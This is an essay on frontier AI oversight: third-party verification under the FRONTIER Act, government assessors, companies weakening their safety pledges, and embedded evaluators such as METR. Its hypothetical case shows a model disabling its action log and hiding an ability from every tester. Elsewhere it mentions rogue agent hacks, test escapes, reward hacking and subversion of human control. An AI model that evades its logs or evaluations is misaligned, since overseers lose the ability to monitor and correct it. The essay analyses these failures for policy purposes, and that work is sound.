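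The weak point is how the government would know that a verifier was failing. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes. But suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict verifier would have a 98% chance of a clean record and the lax one a 90% chance (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), so the government could not tell them apart by results. It would have to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

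Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took up the idea in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- A **large** developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an outsider every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework.
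- A **very large** developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The second duty goes much further. A company can pass an audit of whether it keeps its promises by promising little, but a verifier could still find those promises inadequate. Verifiers would also examine models that a company uses only internally. They could see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before officials saw it. The public would get a redacted version.

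A developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it intends to do about each recommendation, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations, and leaves the question of when corrective action is mandatory to later regulations. But a verifier that finds an imminent danger of catastrophe must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which is close to the power Amodei wants the government to have.

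Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Some in the industry disliked the auditing in an earlier draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one critic who called the auditing "aggressive". According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

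The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection makes it easier to attract verifiers to risky work, but leaves them with little to lose except their licences. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that letting developers choose their own verifiers creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, which is a better incentive than the bill provides, at least for accidents small enough for an insurer to cover.

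### The case for a government assessor

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions whether a market for private AI auditors is needed. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so Khan argues that officials could assess them directly. In Khan's view, this might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, since assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. The government also holds classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm would struggle to obtain.

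Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something similar. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most powerful models to submit them before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The budget looks manageable. Khan reports that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Five assessments at $5 million each would use a quarter of that. Qualified staff are harder to find than money, because they can earn far more at the companies they would be assessing. Many would come from those companies and might hope to return. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and thinks a mix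 of public and private assessors is reasonable.

Khan has the better argument about weapons, where the government knows things that private testers do not. Private auditors may be better placed to spend years inside a company studying how it makes decisions. Both arrangements need capable officials, since a government that cannot assess five developers will also struggle to judge the firms that assess them.

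### What a critic adds

A critic can argue that the standard an auditor holds a company to is wrong. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the software had labelled 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

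Both statements can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 30 in group B will reoffend. The software labels 60 people in group A as high risk, of whom 36 reoffend, and 30 people in group B, of whom 18 reoffend. The high-risk label is therefore right 60% of the time in each group. But the software wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 48%, and only 12 of the 70 in group B, or 17%. ProPublica contributed by arguing for a different standard, since an auditor using the developer's standard could have approved this software.

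Critics could raise the same kind of challenge to the standard in the FRONTIER Act, which treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. They might ask who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the people at risk agreed to the exchange. Brundage and colleagues also leave some dangers outside the focus of their audits, including the gradual loss of human skills and the transformation of the economy. They do not object to studying these dangers, but the dangers are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

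A critic can also ask whether a product should exist at all. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a letter of Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, is this broader kind of moral criticism. It is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, a much wider concern than whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A year earlier, the Pope told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

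Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* shows how an outside critic can identify an injustice that an inspection would miss. An inspector could have checked whether a factory paid the wages it had agreed with its workers. Leo XIII argued that an agreed wage could still be unjust if it was too low to live on, because a worker with no alternative would accept almost any wage. Similarly, an AI company could pass every safety test and still treat people unjustly, for instance by using its customers' loneliness to sell them more of its product.

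Moral criticism has limits. A pope cannot tell whether a safety filter works, and "dignity" has no threshold that an engineer can test. People who reject the Church's teaching may reject its conclusions, and a company can praise an encyclical without changing anything. Olah asked for outside critics when the Vatican presented the encyclical, but this requires very little sacrifice from Anthropic until a critic objects to something profitable.

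### One release and four checkers

A hypothetical developer is about to launch an AI companion for teenagers in Europe. The companion chats, remembers what its users tell it, and can shop and make bookings online.

The safety team runs 400 long tasks. In six of them, or 1.5%, the model switches off the log that records its actions. The team writes a memo asking for a three-week delay to find the cause. Managers decide the problem is too rare to matter and keep the launch date.

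An independent evaluator then gets two weeks of API access, and nobody mentions the memo. The evaluator has time for 50 long tasks. The chance that the problem appears in none of them is 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%, and in this case it doesn't appear. The evaluator would have needed about 200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the evaluator does find that an unusual style of question gets the model to write working attacks on home internet routers, which the safety team had missed. The company fixes this before the launch.

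Six weeks after the launch, the EU's AI Office asks for the company's file. It contains the memo, so officials learn about the disabled logs and the decision to ignore them. The dates in the file also show that the company altered the model after most of its safety tests, although it had told the regulator that the results applied to the version on sale. The AI Office can demand new tests and consider a fine. But teenagers have already been using a product with a known fault for six weeks.

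Meanwhile, a critic with no inside access tries the companion for a month and publishes an article arguing that a company should not sell fourteen-year-olds a substitute for friends, even one that works as advertised. The critic knows nothing about the logs or the routers and has no complaint about them.

| Failure | Safety team | Evaluator | Regulator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes disables its log | **Finds it**, but managers overrule the team | Misses it | **Finds the memo** | Cannot see it |
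| The model writes attacks on routers | Misses it | **Finds it** | Learns of it from the file | Might find it by luck |
| The test results are for an older version | May know | Cannot tell | **Finds it** | Cannot see it |
| The product's purpose may be harmful | Has no authority over it | Was not asked | Has no rule against it | **Raises it** |
| The model hides an ability during tests | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
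| A stronger model runs secretly inside the company | Does not know | Has no access | Finds nothing in the file | Cannot see it |
| Users gradually lose social skills | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Can only predict it |

The safety team did the most important work, but its finding had no effect until someone the managers could not overrule read it. The regulator would probably never have found the problem if the team had not written it down. A better audit could have connected the safety team and the regulator sooner. At level 2 of the scheme, the evaluator would have interviewed the safety staff, heard about the logs before the launch and known to run more long tasks. The evaluator still could not have stopped the launch, but the company would have found it harder to call the problem negligible.

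The critic's objection would remain even if the company fixed every technical fault. Parents, legislators or the company itself would have to decide whether they agreed with the critic.

The last three failures get past all four checkers. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a hidden ability, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But the technical checkers are likely to use similar methods, and a model that can fool one may fool the others, so the chance that all four miss it could be much closer to 50%. Adding another evaluator with the same tests would barely reduce that chance.

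Finding the secret model would take the hardware records from a level 3 or 4 audit, or an employee willing to report it. To detect the loss of social skills, researchers would have to follow users for years and compare them with similar teenagers who did not have the companion. By the time they had an answer, the company might have replaced the model many times.

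## Whether companies keep the rules they set themselves

The safety team in that example found a problem, and its managers ignored it. Real companies have been making promises about responsible AI since well before ChatGPT, so there is now a record of what they do when keeping those promises becomes expensive.

### Ethics and safety teams from 2019 to 2024

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. It cancelled the council nine days later, before the first meeting, after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of the members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

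In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

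Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but the team it cut had helped designers apply them.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people and said the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and former employees told reporters that the team never received close to its 20%. In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more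 powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who led that team, is now the lead author of the auditing scheme with four levels of assurance.

Closing a team does not prove that a company's products became more dangerous, because its members may do the same work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's 20% pledge is better evidence, because it set a number that the company could have met and apparently did not.

### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

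In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

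The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

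Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who is worried about safety may share more than the rules allow, and a company may enforce those rules more strictly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI hasn't said which information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was reasonable. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably also avoid some things that are allowed.

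Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

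People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning probably mean it. But satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, so resignations alone can't show how common these worries are. As some evidence that Coxon and Robinson weren't isolated cases, VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

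### A scorecard of the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models, protect the weights and report the models' limitations. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done to keep them.

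They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores across the 16 companies. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took the top six places.

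The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes match the lower figure.) They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because a company that makes no such models got all four points automatically. Those four points are worth more than 13 percentage points of the total score, so some of the weaker companies look better than they should.

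One indicator concerned the promise to empower "trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it; OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not.

A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons not to describe in detail how a company guards its weights. A point can also be too generous. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show what the commitments changed, because nobody measured the same companies beforehand. All 16 companies reported their models'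 capabilities, for instance, but they would want to do that anyway to attract customers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be specific and require companies to publish proof, for example in a report six months after signing. The White House Accord of September 2026 has deadlines for hiring auditors but, so far, none for publishing their findings.

### The AI Safety Index

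The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. For the July edition, seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, and graded each company from A to F in six areas. They used absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

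No company got more than a C+. The table compares the four companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 | Index grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C- |

The two studies agree fairly well on which companies do more, but their scores measure different things. OpenAI scored 83.3% in one because it could document most of what it promised in 2023, and a C in the other because the experts think it does too little, whatever it promised. A company that makes easy promises can do well on the first measure and still fail the second.

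The experts were harshest about plans for controlling very powerful AI, where the best grade was D+. They also found that companies' treatment of internal critics didn't always match their policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and about three months before the dismissals became public, the experts said OpenAI's record was inconsistent with its own. They said Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

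The index has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier study, since it relies on public documents and a survey that only five companies answered. The institute has to assume that what companies report is true because it can't verify it. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a C or whether it is an average of very different opinions.

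The grades may also be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The grades are best read as the opinion of well-informed people who worry about advanced AI. The reviewers' finding that four companies weakened their safety frameworks depends much less on opinion, because the old and new versions are public.

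### How the pause commitments changed

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, each included some promise to hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate. All three have since qualified or dropped that promise.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (2023) | To consider a pause, depending on what competitors do (February 2026) | "Heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation |
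| OpenAI | No release above "medium risk" (2023) | Release at "high" with safeguards, and possible changes if a rival releases a dangerous model (April 2025) | A sharper focus on the most important risks and on safeguards that work in practice |
| Google DeepMind | To "put on hold further deployment or development" if safeguards were not ready, or to add other protections (2024) | Adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (2025) | Safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer uses them |

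Anthropic made the clearest break with its own rules when it changed the original pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework (quoted in PC Gamer). It released the third version on 24 February, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the change because of competition and weak regulation. An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

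A serious argument for this is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones end up building the most powerful AI. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The new version also adds outside reviews of the company's risk reports, which the index's experts welcomed.

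But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when rivals are catching up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with leading Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He also says that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient." In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

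OpenAI's change was smaller than it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards. But the old scale measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new one measures what a model could do without them. A dangerous model with good safeguards could have counted as "medium" under the old rules and "high" under the new ones, and OpenAI could have released it under either.

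Two other changes matter more. OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a risk to test for before release, and now relies on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its models. It also allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so, including that the company publicly disclose the adjustment.

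Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework was clearer and better organised. It also put much more emphasis on the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, which looks farsighted after the Hugging Face incident. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he points out that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

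OpenAI is changing the framework again. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI was revising its most demanding rule just as that rule first applied to one of its models.

**Google DeepMind** has attracted less attention, perhaps because its first promise was vaguer. The index's reviewers say it has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but they credit it with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.

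A promise that depends on competitors can still be useful. In the earlier example of two firms that meet repeatedly, each could keep the other cautious by threatening to race if the other did. This works only if each firm knows exactly what would release the other from its promise. The frameworks don't specify which competitors count, how much less careful a competitor has to be, or who decides. Any of the three companies could probably find a rival that justified relaxing its rules, which would then give the other two an excuse to relax theirs.

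The companies have reversed other policies too. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their AI, but all four began seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026.

### When companies did hold back

Anthropic has behaved better since February than its new policy requires. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although no law stopped it from selling the model widely. The model could write working attacks on unknown software flaws, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the index. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public about two months later, in June.

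The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity and good relations with the partners it chose. But a developer interested only in quick sales would have released the model, so the decision counts in favour of self-governance.

Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training this summer. Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's pause included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

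On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

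Anthropic made other sacrifices at the same time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone.

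The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, was less impressed by the delay. It modelled the six weeks as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such models are uncertain, but it is plausible that the postponement is much shorter than the wait, because other companies don't wait and researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the eventual training run starts from a better position.

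So the delay gives Anthropic more time to secure one model, but hardly gives the world more time to prepare. The extra time for security is still worth having. If thieves stole the weights of a very capable model, for example, the company could not get them back, and six weeks of security work might prevent the theft.

The cost of the delay is harder to judge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Perhaps investors liked the caution, or perhaps they thought six weeks would make little difference. Either way, their reaction weakens the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone. In February, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that one company could not do so without help from regulators. Nine months later Anthropic did it without a new law, though only for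 a few weeks.

### Three ways for a rule to fail

People often say that AI companies "break their promises", but that covers several different problems, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes a company breaks its own rule. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish safety information with every significant new model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. Google said the March release had been experimental. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months. If the former employees are right, OpenAI also broke its promise about 20% of its computing power. An auditor with access to a company's records can catch failures like these, and publicity or a fine can discourage them.

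Anthropic's policy allowed revisions, so the company did not break its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February. An auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its current rules would have found nothing wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a target therefore has a reason to lower the target first. Legislators could require notice before a weaker rule takes effect, or stop a company from weakening a rule that already applies to a model it is building.

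Some companies' rules are too weak. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so a less capable model could escape from a test without OpenAI violating that part of its policy. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so a launch against the group's advice would not break the rules. The index's reviewers found that xAI's danger thresholds had no effect on whether it released a model. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework. Somebody outside the company has to judge whether its rules are good enough, as the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would.

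Clear breaches of safety frameworks seem rare, or at least rarely discovered. The main weakness of self-governance so far is that companies write modest rules and revise them when they become inconvenient. Auditors who only check compliance would miss most of this.

### What a good record would look like

Counting kept promises would be misleading, because most promises require little sacrifice. Suppose a company makes 20 commitments and keeps 18, including the 16 it would have kept anyway. Its success rate is 90%, but it kept only two of the four that required a sacrifice. Those four are much better evidence of whether the public can rely on it.

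The most convincing evidence that a company keeps its own rules would be a case where it published a rule well before it mattered, with a threshold that outsiders could measure, and a model crossed that threshold while competitors were close behind. The company would hold the model back even though the delay hurt its business, and someone outside its control would confirm that it had met its own conditions before it went ahead. If it wanted to weaken the rule, it would wait until the change affected no model.

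OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to a company keeping its own rule. When Astra reached the threshold in a rule OpenAI had published more than a year earlier, the company paused some of its training and strengthened its defences. But the break-in at Hugging Face had prompted at least part of that pause, and OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's delay was voluntary and apparently sincere, but no published rule triggered it, and Amodei hasn't said what level of security or alignment would be enough to end it.

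Amodei made a larger promise in the same essay. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a more general form of the old pause commitment, but it sets no threshold for stopping. Anthropic could make the promise easier to believe by publishing the standard its next model has to meet and letting the evaluators inside the company report whether that standard has been met before pretraining starts in January.

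## Whether auditors invited by a developer can be independent

Anthropic already has evaluators who could make such a report. In October 2026 it gave six people from the non-profit evaluator METR almost as much access as an employee has. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The public can rely on these evaluators only if they would publish bad news about a developer as readily as good news, and their position gives them some reasons not to.

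The developer chooses the evaluator, decides what they may see, sometimes pays them, and can decline to invite them back. This can distort the results even if everybody is honest. Suppose five evaluators weigh the evidence differently when estimating the chance that a new model will cause a serious accident, and their estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, an average of 3%. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the one who will sincerely estimate 1%.

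Personal ties are another problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close connections with the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

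METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the conflict of interest remains. The field is so small that a developer would struggle to find capable evaluators with no such ties. METR has in the past denied being an auditor, so part of the problem is that others describe its work as stronger oversight than it is.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and share their conclusions. METR's team has company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk team does. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks. This comparison makes the team look more independent than it is, since bank examiners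 are government officials and a bank cannot remove them.

Anthropic also set out criteria for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. That gives Accenture a financial interest in Claude's reputation, even if it owns no shares in Anthropic.

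OpenAI calls its arrangement a pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which between them will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out that behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

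Transluce, a non-profit research group, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
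|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Close to an employee's | A secure environment on site, within agreed limits |
| **Scope** | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Particular questions about alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| **Length** | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| **Payment and funding** | No fee for the November assessment, but free use of models | METR and Transluce are non-profits; Apollo and Goodfire also do commercial work |
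| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| **Delay** | METR published its November assessment a week after finishing work at Anthropic | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
| **Right to publish** | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes its own findings |

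OpenAI's pilot falls short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but did not keep Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

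The agreed limits matter because an assessor who is allowed to study only alignment tests can do that job perfectly and never learn that a manager ignored a security warning. Short contracts also make the threat of not being invited back more immediate. If OpenAI decides on a second phase soon after the first, it will have the assessors' reports when it chooses whom to keep.

OpenAI's rules include some protections, such as disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a process for settling disputes. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. If Apollo finds no problem, this right lets it tell readers whether it searched thoroughly or OpenAI withheld the relevant records.

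Developers have some good reasons to restrict outsiders. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an attacker who got into its systems might learn the secrets of two rivals.

An assessor can also have ties to a developer's competitor. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, invested in it as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. That might make Goodfire tougher on OpenAI, or more careful to avoid looking biased. It also shows how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to any frontier developer.

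### What METR found at Anthropic

METR carried out the most informative test of these arrangements so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

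In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, which implies that without AI the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

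Readers can check part of METR's evidence, a published analysis of a composite score from many benchmarks. Its main estimate was that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would hardly matter, while 2.9 would mean that research was moving at nearly triple its old speed. Readers therefore cannot settle the question from the public figures, and METR relied on private evidence to reach its conclusion.

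Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability researchers get from the same computing power), forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Without this evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR could reveal where the redactions affected its findings and shared its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

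Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a sensible concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding a fact that was merely embarrassing, and the public would have to rely on METR's description to tell the difference.

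In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full evidence without giving it to competitors.

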